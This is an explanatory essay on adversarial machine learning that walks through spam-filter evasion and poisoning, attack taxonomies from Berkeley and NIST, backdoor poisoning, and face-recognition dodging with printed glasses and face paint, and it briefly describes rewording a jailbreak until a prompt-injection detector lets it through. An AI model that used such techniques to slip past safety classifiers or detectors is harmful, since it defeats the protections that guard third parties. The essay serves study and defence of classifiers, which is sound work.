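# Integrity attacks on classifiers: moving inputs across a decision boundary

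## How a classifier guards something

An integrity attack on a classifier is an attempt to make it give a wrong answer by altering its input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, malware or harmless file, the owner's face or someone else's. When a classifier guards something, its answer decides what gets through or who gets in, so somebody has a reason to want a wrong one. A spammer may reword an advertisement until the filter delivers it, and an impostor may hold a mask up to a camera. Researchers began studying such attacks around 2004, with spam filters, and about ten years later showed that neural networks for recognising images are also vulnerable. The field is now called adversarial machine learning.

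Guards work in different ways, but the same few terms describe the three kinds discussed here. An email filter sorts messages into folders based on their words and headers. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto a face, builds a depth map and an infrared image, turns both into a mathematical representation and compares that with the representation of the enrolled owner. A newer kind of guard checks the input to language models for prompt injection, which is text that smuggles in instructions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares such detectors in a set-up where each one receives a single input string and either blocks it at the gateway or forwards it unmodified.

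### Features, score and threshold

A classifier represents its input, such as an email or a face, as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ called features, each of which measures a property of the input. In a simple spam filter, each feature stands for one word, and $x_i$ is 1 if the message contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes a single number, the score, from the features and flags the input if the score is above a fixed threshold.

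A toy filter with six words is enough to show the parts at work:

| Word | free | winner | click | invoice | meeting | thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, ignores all other words, and flags the message if the total is above 4:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{flag if } s(x) > 4.$$

A spam message with the words "free", "winner" and "click" scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the filter flags it. A legitimate message from a colleague about a free lunch, with a link to click before the meeting, contains "free", "click" and "meeting". It scores 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, which is not above the threshold of 4, so it passes.

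SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, works like the toy filter but has many more features. These features are rules, such as one that checks for three exclamation marks in the subject line. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the filter adds the scores of all the rules that apply and declares the message spam if the sum reaches the required value, whereas the toy filter requires a score strictly above its threshold. The default required value is 5.0, and it is unchanged in Apache SpamAssassin's manual for version 4.0.2.

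Weights can come from a person's judgement or from data. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked with naive Bayes, then the standard learning method for spam, which counts how often each feature turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. Writing + for spam and − for legitimate mail, the score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

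The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is one feature's contribution, which is positive when the feature is more typical of spam than of legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, a word about seven times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail contributes about +2. The formula assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption is false, but it keeps the score a plain sum, and the method works well in practice.

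The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the threshold divides it in two. The decision boundary is the surface between the two parts, where the classifier's output changes from one class to the other. For the toy filter, it is the flat surface $s(x) = 4$ in six-dimensional space. A neural network usually computes one score per class and outputs the highest-scoring class, so its boundary lies wherever the top two scores are equal. This surface can bend in complicated ways.

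The protected region is the set of inputs that trigger a security consequence. In the toy filter, that consequence is being blocked. Six words that may each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and the protected region is the 12 that score above 4. In Face ID, the consequence is unlocking the phone instead, so the protected region is the set of inputs that unlock it.

### Two kinds of error

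A classifier used as a guard can miss a malicious input, which is a false negative, or flag a legitimate one, which is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that it misses, so the two rates have different denominators. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* gives the example of a filter tested on 1,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The filter puts two legitimate messages in the spam folder, a false-positive rate of 0.13%, and leaves 30 spam messages in the inbox, a false-negative rate of 3%.

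People who build biometric systems use other names for these errors. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a standard for testing face, fingerprint and voice recognition, defines a false accept as a false claim of identity that the system accepts, and a false reject as a true claim that it rejects. An accepted impostor is a malicious input that the classifier did not flag, so it is a false negative in this report's terms. An engineer who thinks of a match as the "positive" result might call it a false positive.

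Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose the owner of the toy filter lowers the threshold from 4 to 3. The filter now catches a spam message that it used to miss, which scores 4 because its only listed word is "free". But it also flags the colleague's message about lunch, which scores 4 too. No threshold can separate these two messages, because they have the same score. Lowering the threshold only adds inputs to the flagged set (here it grows from 12 combinations to 18), so on any given collection of mail, false negatives fall or stay level while false positives rise or stay level. To reduce both at once, the owner has to change the score itself, with better features or better weights.

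Measurements on real mail give an idea of the price. jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), a post by one of the filter's developers, reports the error rates from the tests that accompanied a release of that time:

| Threshold | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.43% (290) | 0.26% (313) |
| 4.0 | 0.15% (104) | 0.91% (1,084) |
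| 4.5 | 0.10% (68) | 1.13% (1,345) |
| 5.0 (default) | 0.06% | 1.49% |

As the threshold drops, the classifier catches fewer additional spam messages for each additional legitimate message it loses. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 catches 261 more spam messages and loses 36 more legitimate ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Lowering it from 4.0 to 3.0 catches another 771 and loses another 186, about four to one.

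The developers deliberately set the default well away from the point where the two rates are equal, so that the filter misses more spam but flags less legitimate mail. Fawcett's *“In vivo” spam filtering* gives the usual reason: a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a legitimate message that the server deletes may be important and disappears without trace. A false positive does much less harm if the filter only moves the message to a folder that someone checks later. The right setting also depends on who uses the filter, so the Apache SpamAssassin documentation describes the default as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

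If the costs are known, the threshold follows from them. Let $U(a,b)$ be the value to the filter's owner of answering $a$ when the truth is $b$. Dalvi and colleagues flag a message when flagging has the higher expected value, which comes to

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} > \frac{U(-,-)-U(+,-)}{U(+,+)-U(-,+)}.$$

They gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each missed spam message a value of −1, then tried three penalties for flagging a legitimate message. A penalty of 10 makes the right-hand side (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter flags a message only when its estimated probability of being spam is at least about 85%. A penalty of 100 raises that threshold to about 98%, and 1,000 raises it to about 99.8%. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, missed spam rose from 94 to 124 to 165 messages as the penalty increased, while the number of legitimate messages wrongly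 flagged fell from two to one and stayed at one.

Each of these rates applies only to the filter and mail tested. The test results that ship with Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.2 include a run at a threshold of 5.0 in which the filter flagged 2.75% of legitimate mail and missed 13.9% of spam. Both rates are far worse than in 2008, but they do not show that the filter itself has become worse, because the mail and the configuration were different. The run used score set 1, which jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* lists as the one without the filter's learned word statistics.

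### Inputs drawn at random and inputs that someone chose

The usual measure of a classifier is its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples it did not see in training. For a guard, this is a poor summary even without an attacker, because it combines the two kinds of error. In the collection just mentioned, a filter that never flags anything would be right about all 2,412 legitimate messages and so reach 83% accuracy.

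Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on new inputs, provided that those inputs come from the same source as the test examples and are drawn at random. An attacker who chooses inputs based on how the classifier answers breaks that condition. If the classifier is wrong on one input in a million, a random sample will hardly ever contain such an input, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then use it repeatedly.

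Biometrics practitioners measure errors with random strangers separately from errors with deliberate impostors. Apple says the probability that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1,000,000 with a single enrolled appearance. The probability is higher for twins and siblings who look alike, and Apple's figure does not cover a person with a mask, against whom Apple uses separate anti-spoofing networks. Testers estimate such rates by comparing samples from different people who are not trying to resemble each other. They used to call these comparisons "impostor trials", but the definition that the FIDO Alliance now takes from the international vocabulary includes a warning that such trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". For real impostors, the FIDO standard uses a different measure, the share of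 presentations with one type of fake that the whole system accepts. A 2021 revision limited that share to 15% at one level and 7% at a stricter one, though either rate would be unacceptable for random strangers.

Classifiers become less accurate as the world changes, even when no one is attacking them. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that words came and went in bursts. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all peaked in the eighteenth week, when a money-transfer fraud was circulating, and "christmas" peaked around Christmas. The proportion of spam also varied, ranging from 32% to 90% of one person's daily mail over a single month. Statisticians call this concept drift, and some learning methods adapt to it by giving more weight to recent data.

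Spammers who write "v.ia.g.ra" are reacting to the filter, and Fawcett discusses them separately from drift. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for drift allow the process that generates the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to be a function of the classifier. One can test for this dependence by imagining a different filter in place of the actual one. The Nigerian fraud would have filled inboxes in the same week whatever words the filters counted, but nobody would have put full stops inside "viagra" if no filter had checked for the word. After ordinary drift, a fresh sample of mail again gives a reliable estimate of the filter's performance. With an adversary, that estimate can become outdated on the day the new filter goes live, because installing the filter changes the mail.

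In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters against both ordinary drift and deliberate attack. To imitate drift, they trained a filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list and tested it on a second collection, made up of conference and job announcements and different spam. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second collection. Then they let a simulated spammer, who knew the filter completely, add up to 20 words to each message. Before the attack, on the linguistics collection with the lowest of the three penalties, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and classified about 97% of all mail correctly. After the attack, it missed all 481 and still flagged two legitimate messages, so its owner would have been slightly better off with no filter. Few real spammers know a filter's weights exactly, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a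 forecast, but the 97% accuracy gave no indication that such a failure was possible.

The simulated spammer left the original text of each message unchanged because an advertisement that no longer sells anything is useless to him even if it reaches the inbox. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a similar attack on a platform that screens uploaded images, where the attacker alters a forbidden picture "just enough to evade flagging while remaining recognisably the same content". In both cases, the attacker wants to change the classifier's decision while keeping the input fit for its original purpose.

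## What counts as an integrity violation

The spammer who pads an advertisement with innocent words and the uploader who retouches a forbidden picture change only what they send to the classifier. Other attackers tamper with the examples a classifier learns from, and some want it to block harmless inputs rather than pass harmful ones. A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a taxonomy that distinguishes these cases. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented the first version, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended it, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added another kind of harm.

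### Three axes

The taxonomy describes an attack by its influence, its security violation and its specificity.

Influence describes whether the attacker can affect training. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data and so helps shape the classifier. Researchers now usually call this poisoning. In an exploratory attack, the attacker can't affect training but can send inputs to the trained classifier and perhaps observe its outputs. Exploratory attacks include evasion, but also inputs that the attacker sends only to learn about the classifier.

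The security violation is the harm to the classifier's owner. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by causing false positives that block harmless inputs. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the classifier's answers to infer confidential information about its training data, which can happen without a single misclassification. (Elsewhere in computer security, "integrity" usually means that nobody has altered data without permission, so the word is easy to misread here.)

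Integrity attacks vary in specificity, from targeted to indiscriminate. A spammer who has one particular advertisement to deliver is making a targeted attack, while one who has hundreds of variants and is content if any of them arrives is making an indiscriminate attack.

For a spam filter that regularly retrains on new mail, Barreno and colleagues give an example for each combination of influence and violation:

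| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: good mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that use the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to trust them | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to distrust them |
| Exploratory | Disguise the spam | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

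Each of the four can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes of attack. In the causative integrity example, the planned spam reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless message reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same nine different words, so a filter that records only which words are present classifies them the same way. If it learns to accept the harmless message, it will accept the spam too.

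The forged-sender attack hardly involves the classifier. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning parts of systems. They suspected that an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service and cannot influence training has easier ways to do so.

### The game between defender and attacker

Huang and colleagues also describe an attack as a game in which each side moves once:

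1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$, which is a procedure for turning training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker, who may know $H$, chooses a procedure $A^{(\text{train})}$ for corrupting the training data and a procedure $A^{(\text{eval})}$ for corrupting the inputs that the classifier will meet later.

The outcome then follows from these choices. Training on the corrupted data set $D^{(\text{train})}$ produces a classifier

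$$f = H\big(D^{(\text{train})}\big),$$

which labels the inputs in the corrupted test set $D^{(\text{eval})}$. Comparing each answer $f(x)$ with the true class $y$ shows how well each side has done.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can do. In an exploratory attack there is no $A^{(\text{train})}$, so the attacker affects only the test inputs, and $f$ is the classifier the defender intended. The other two axes describe whether the attacker wants false negatives or false positives, and whether the attacker wants them on a few inputs or on many.

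In Barreno and colleagues' version of the game, each result has a cost $C(x, f(x), y)$ that depends on the input, the classifier's answer and the true class. An integrity attack corresponds to a cost function that is high for false negatives, and a targeted attack to one that is high for only a few inputs. The attacker's procedure takes the trained classifier $f$ as an input, so the attack can depend on the classifier, which methods for ordinary drift don't account for.

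### Three definitions

Huang and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that causes intrusions to be classified as normal. If 1 stands for malicious and 0 for harmless, a violation is an input with $y = 1$ and $f(x) = 0$. Because this definition depends only on the error, anyone who has the inputs, the classifier's answers and the true classes can count the violations without knowing anything about the attacker's plans.

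*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) defines an integrity violation as an attack that gives the attacker access to the service or resource the classifier protects. An attack violates availability if it denies that access to legitimate users. These definitions suit classifiers that control access, such as at a door or a login. For example, the paper classes an impostor's attempt to pass as a particular user as a targeted integrity violation.

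Biggio and colleagues simulated spoofing attacks on a system that combines a face score and a fingerprint score, using comparison scores from 517 people. At a threshold that admitted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted about 0.1% of impostors who did not imitate anyone. It accepted about 10% of impostors when each presented a perfect copy of the genuine user's face, and about 70% when each presented a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that these figures may be too pessimistic, because real fakes are rarely perfect. The share of genuine users admitted did not change, so the owner could not have noticed the attack from their complaints.

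The error-based and access-based definitions usually agree, because attackers usually get access through a false negative. They disagree when only one of the two occurs. For example, a spammer may disguise an advertisement so heavily that it passes the filter but no longer sells anything. This is a false negative, but the spammer gains little from it. An attacker may also get access because someone has switched the classifier off, which involves no false negative.

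A third definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". The definition mentions neither malicious inputs nor access.

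This makes it useful for classifiers with many classes. Vassilev and colleagues list an attack that makes a road-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Neither sign is malicious, so it is unclear what a false negative would be, and nobody gains access to anything, but the error could serve someone who wants to cause a crash. A classifier with two classes can be wrong in two ways, but one with ten classes can be wrong in 90, since it can mistake each class for any of the other nine. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to two classes because they found that generalising the analysis of errors was "not straightforward". They argued that most systems in practice make one basic distinction anyway, such as between messages that the user will see and messages that the user will not, which is reasonable for a spam filter but not for a road-sign classifier.

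The cost function in their game could handle the larger problem if someone assigned a cost to each of the 90 errors. In effect, the NIST definition counts the errors that benefit the attacker, but it doesn't specify which ones those are. If the classifier labels an altered stop sign as a yield sign, an attacker who wanted any error has succeeded, while one who wanted a speed-limit sign has failed. The number of violations in the same record of inputs and outputs therefore depends on what one assumes about the attacker.

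Under the NIST wording, integrity and availability violations can also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. An attacker can cause this by making a classifier wrong about nearly everything, and those wrong predictions also serve the attacker's objective. To separate the two, we can require that an integrity violation make a system give a wrong output that serves the attacker while the system keeps working for others. The impostor with a copied fingerprint meets this condition because the system still admits genuine users as before. Someone who deliberately causes a false positive against one chosen victim can also meet it, although Huang and colleagues would class that as an availability attack.

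### Misuse as a separate goal

For generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a class, Vassilev and colleagues keep the goals of violating integrity, availability and privacy and add misuse. In a misuse attack, someone deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how a system is used, such as training that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat such restrictions.

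Read literally, the definition of an integrity violation already covers many jailbreaks, because the model does something its owner meant it not to do and the output serves the attacker. Jailbreaks seem to have a separate category because they harm different people. Vassilev and colleagues associate integrity violations with people and businesses that rely on a model's output and can be harmed when an attacker exploits that trust. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the only user and receives exactly the output requested, while the restrictions exist to protect third parties.

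Attackers can use the same technique for different goals. The NIST index of attacks on generative models lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The classification also depends on which system is being considered. Suppose a detector screens prompts before they reach a language model, and an attacker rewords a jailbreak until the detector lets it through. The detector's false negative is an ordinary integrity violation. If the model then complies, the attack on the whole system is misuse.

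### A spam filter that learns to block good mail

Huang and colleagues describe two poisoning attacks that are harder to classify under these definitions. One targets SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Like a naive Bayes filter, SpamBayes learns a score for each word from past mail. But it has two thresholds instead of one, so it can label a message as good, unsure or spam.

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends the victim emails that contain a very large vocabulary, such as an entire English dictionary. The victim's filter trains on them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word they contain. The scores of common words are hard to change because the filter has already trained on many good messages that contain them. Most words are rare, though, and a few attack messages can change their scores greatly. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message,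 but a typical message contains several rare words, so good mail starts to look like spam to the filter.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, introduced the attack in 2008 and found that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, where 1% is about ten emails:

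| Words in the attack emails | Good mail labelled good | Good mail labelled spam | Spam labelled good | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 12% | 0.0% | 98% |
| Common words from Usenet (online discussion groups) | 47% | 24% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 83% | 0.0% | 100% |

The remaining messages are those that the filter labelled "unsure". The attack with every possible word is a theoretical limit, since nobody could write such an email, but the two practical versions also do serious damage. All three make the filter better at catching spam. About a fifth of spam reaches the user labelled "good" or "unsure" without an attack, compared with less than 2% after any of the three.

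A spammer might still want this result. Someone who keeps losing good mail is likely to turn the filter off, and will then see all the spam. The attacker could also be a business owner who wants a competitor to miss its customers' orders.

By the error-based definition, the dictionary attack is not an integrity violation, because it causes false positives and reduces false negatives. It fits both of the descriptions of availability attacks that Huang and colleagues give, one referring to errors of both kinds that make a system unusable and the other only to false positives. The access-based definition is harder to apply. The attack denies the user access to legitimate mail, which is an availability violation, but if the user switches off the filter, the spammer also gains access to the inbox. The attack also meets the literal NIST wording for an integrity violation, since the wrong predictions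 are what the spammer wanted. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless class it as availability poisoning, and requiring that the system keep working for others leads to the same classification. The spammer's access to the inbox results from the user's decision to switch off the filter, since the poisoned classifier never let the spam through.

The security-violation axis therefore determines how the attack is classified. The influence axis only shows that the attack is causative, which would also be true if the attacker had trained the filter to accept spam. Huang and colleagues considered that alternative unrealistic for a filter that serves one person or a small organisation. Users would have to label the attacker's messages as good mail, and tricking them into marking a strange message as spam is much easier.

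An attack's specificity affects how well a defence works against it. Barreno and colleagues tested a method that rejects a training message if adding it makes the filter noticeably less accurate on a set of known messages. It rejected every dictionary email. It did worse against a focused attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one expected email and poisons only those, because damage to a single future message hardly shows up in a test on other messages. The method removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

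### A traffic detector that learns to ignore a flood

The second target is a detector that monitors the links of a large computer network for unusual traffic volumes, such as the flood in a denial-of-service attack. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In ordinary traffic, the volumes on different links rise and fall together in a few regular patterns. The detector treats variation along those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls outside them.

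*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines how to poison such a detector and how to defend it. The attacker sends meaningless traffic, called chaff, along the route that the later flood will take, which makes the volume on that route vary more. Because the method looks for directions of high variance, it begins to treat large swings on that route as normal, and the flood no longer stands out. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry raised the detector's false-negative rate from 3.67% to 28% within one week of training, using chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%.

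A more patient attacker can spread the poisoning over several weeks, which Huang and colleagues call "boiling frog" poisoning. In the simulation, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it had flagged. The attacker began with a little chaff and increased the amount each week by a fixed percentage, between 1% and 15%. Most of the chaff passed as normal, entered the next training set and made the detector slightly more tolerant of the next increase. Growth of 5% or 15% a week raised the false-negative rate significantly within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks but was harder to notice.

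This traffic attack and the dictionary attack are both causative, but they differ on the security-violation axis. The traffic attack causes false negatives, so it violates the detector's integrity. It is also targeted, because it prepares the detector to miss a flood along one particular route. The flood itself attacks the network's availability, but the classification concerns what happened to the detector. "Access" is a slightly awkward word for what the attacker gains, since the aim is to overload something rather than use it. Biggio and colleagues still class a similar poisoning of an intrusion detector as an integrity violation, because malicious traffic passes as legitimate.

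The poisoning chapter of the NIST taxonomy is less consistent. Vassilev and colleagues say there that availability poisoning typically harms a model's performance on all inputs, while targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity on a small set of them. This ties the kind of violation to the number of inputs affected, which is a separate question in the Berkeley taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list an attack on detectors in industrial control systems under availability, although it lets real attacks go undetected. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, it would be an integrity attack.

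### Evasion and the other routes

In the traffic attack, the attacker doesn't need to disguise the flood because they have already changed the detector, and they can stop sending chaff before the flood begins. An evasion attack instead changes the malicious input and leaves the classifier alone. In the game's notation, the traffic attack uses only $A^{(\text{train})}$ and evasion uses only $A^{(\text{eval})}$, but either can produce the same false negative.

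An attacker can also poison a detector by giving it harmless copies of a future attack during training. Biggio and colleagues simulated this with an intrusion detector that represents each network packet by how often each byte value occurs in it. If an attacker shuffles the bytes of a malicious packet, the packet no longer does any damage, but its feature vector stays the same. The detector can therefore learn from harmless packets to accept the real intrusion. With one detector setting, which performed slightly better without attacks, performance dropped sharply once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker. With a setting that produced a smoother decision boundary, performance barely changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%.

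Newsome and colleagues used another method against Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise malicious code by features its samples shared. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds irrelevant features to all the malicious samples that the system sees during training. Polygraph learns to treat these features as necessary to the attack. The attacker then leaves them out, and the system no longer recognises the code.

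A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the inputs. Gu and colleagues demonstrated one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and relabeling those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it assigned any later image with the patch to it. Other attackers may be able to alter the model's parameters or source code directly. The NIST index lists seven types of attack under integrity violations for classifiers and similar systems, and five of them are forms of poisoning. The other two are evasion and black-box evasion, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs.

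Evasion requires the least access, because a security classifier has to accept inputs from strangers to do its job. A spammer can always send another email, but may have no way to get messages with the desired label into the filter's training data. When Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011, most of the attacks spammers were known to use against working filters were evasion attacks, which disguised words typical of spam or added words typical of good mail.

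## Leaving a region and entering one

A spammer disguises an advertisement to move it out of the region that a filter blocks, while an impostor tries to get into the region that a face-recognition system admits. Both are evasion attacks, but one direction is often harder than the other, and a change that stops one attacker can help the other.

Let $R$ be a set of inputs that the classifier treats alike. Let $S(x)$ be the allowed set of an input $x$, which contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce and that still serve the attacker's purpose. The two attacks are then:

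$$\text{leaving } R:\quad x \in R,\ \text{ find } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } x' \notin R$$

$$\text{entering } R:\quad x \notin R,\ \text{ find } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } x' \in R$$

Leaving $R$ is the same as entering the region outside it, so whether we say an attack leaves or enters depends on which region we name. If $R$ is the protected region, the spammer leaves it and someone who unlocks a stranger's phone enters it.

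### Any wrong class, or a chosen one

A classifier with many classes divides its inputs into many regions. Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack untargeted if any incorrect class will do, and targeted if the attacker selects the class. An untargeted attack therefore only has to move the input out of the true class's region, while a targeted attack has to move it into the region of the selected class.

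"Targeted" has a different meaning in the Berkeley taxonomy, where it describes an attack on particular inputs or victims. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) warn that the two uses are easy to confuse, and they use "specific" and "generic" errors to describe whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class or any wrong class. A fugitive who wants cameras to misidentify one particular face, and doesn't care whose name they return, is making an attack that is targeted in the Berkeley sense but untargeted in the sense that refers to the output class.

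Entering a chosen region can't be easier than leaving one's own, as long as the regions don't overlap. Let $c_t(x)$ be the smallest change that moves $x$ into class $t$, and let $y$ be the true class. To leave, the attacker only has to reach the nearest wrong class:

$$c_{\text{leave}}(x) = \min_{t \neq y} c_t(x) \le c_t(x) \quad \text{for every } t \neq y.$$

Suppose an input is at distances 2, 5 and 11 from the regions of the three wrong classes. It has to move 2 to leave its own region, but an average of 6 to enter the region of a wrong class picked at random. With thousands of classes, the nearest is likely to be much closer than a typical one. But an impostor who would accept passing as any of 500 employees only has to reach the nearest of 500 regions.

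With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the minimum is over a single number and the gap disappears. Malware that leaves the "malicious" region can only land in the "harmless" one. Crossing the boundary can still be harder in one direction than in the other, because attackers may start at different distances from it. In the toy spam filter, which flags scores above 4, a spam message that scores 9 has to lose 5 points to escape. The colleague's message about lunch scores exactly 4, so any increase gets it blocked.

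### Glasses that fool a face classifier

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested both directions on neural networks that match a face to one name on a fixed list. They call the attacks dodging, in which the attacker wants the network to identify her as anyone else, and impersonation, in which she wants to be identified as one particular person. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the same four researchers used these terms as synonyms for untargeted and targeted attacks.

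Three of the researchers wore glasses with a coloured pattern printed on the frames. A new pair for each attack cost about 22 cents to print. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded:

| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
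| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the six rows, dodging worked 96% of the time and impersonation 68%. The wearers had full knowledge of the networks and posed in a room without exterior windows, so these rates are probably higher than an attacker on the street could expect. The gap between the two rates is more reliable, because the same people attempted both attacks under the same conditions. But with only three wearers and six randomly chosen targets, its size could easily differ in another test.

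Some of the variation comes from the individual faces. Wearer C couldn't dodge the ten-person network until he switched to larger frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, because he was the only person wearing them in its training photographs.

They also edited photographs digitally, changing only the frames of the glasses, to attack a network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities. Dodging always succeeded, and impersonation succeeded in 92% of attempts. On the two smaller networks, both succeeded every time. They attribute the failed impersonations to other people's regions, which can lie between the attacker and the target and force the attacker to cross several boundaries.

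The last column of the table gives results when the network accepts a name only if its probability is above a threshold, which was 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one. Average impersonation success falls to 54%. The threshold doesn't hinder dodging, because an attacker whose face gets no name has also dodged recognition.

The number of attempts also matters. Sharif and colleagues note that a 16% success rate may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. Someone dodging a surveillance camera may need to succeed many times, because the camera may take many pictures and a single correct match can be enough to identify them. At wearer B's rate of 97.22% per picture, the chance of dodging 30 pictures in a row would be about 43% if the pictures were independent. Successive pictures of one face are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

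Newer tests suggest that dodging is difficult without a disguise made for the wearer. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted the same set of stripe and chevron patterns on the faces of 20 people and tested ten recognition models on photographs of them. Without paint, the models were on average 99.5% accurate at recognising that two photographs showed the same person. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the most effective optimised pattern to 80.2%.

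The effect varied widely between models. The most effective pattern reduced one model's accuracy from 99.5% to 48.7%, but all three models built on transformers, a newer type of neural network, stayed above 90%. The attack had looked much stronger on computer-generated pictures of painted faces, where average accuracy fell to 26.2%. The physical test used good light, and all the pictures of each person were taken on the same day, which made recognition easier than it would be in a crowd.

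The earlier wearers had glasses designed for their own faces and for a network they knew, so these results don't show that face recognition has become harder to dodge since 2016.

### When one face matches two people

The glasses experiments used networks that choose one name from a list. Many face-recognition systems instead compare two faces. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes two attacks on such systems: obfuscation, in which the attacker avoids a match with their own photograph, and impersonation, in which they obtain a match with someone else's.

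Such a system turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding and declares a match if two embeddings are similar enough. The region of an enrolled person $a$ is

$$R_a = \{x : \operatorname{sim}(x, a) > \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Two people's regions can overlap, so an attacker can enter someone else's region without leaving their own.

The overlap can be surprisingly large. Suppose the system measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between embeddings, and two enrolled people have similarity $s$ to each other. The embedding halfway between them then has the same similarity to both:

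$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}.$$

For two people with $s = 0$, this is about 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.6 the halfway embedding matches both of them. The formula doesn't guarantee that any real photograph produces this embedding, but *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports unaltered face images that match two identities.

They also tested altered images made without access to the model under attack. Most of the images that impersonated someone else still matched the attacker. This matters to a criminal who wants to get in as another person without leaving a record of their own face. The two aims compete, because a change that moves the image away from the attacker's region can partly undo the change that moved it into the victim's. Simply combining the two aims gave poor results, but Zhou and colleagues propose a method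 for achieving both at once.

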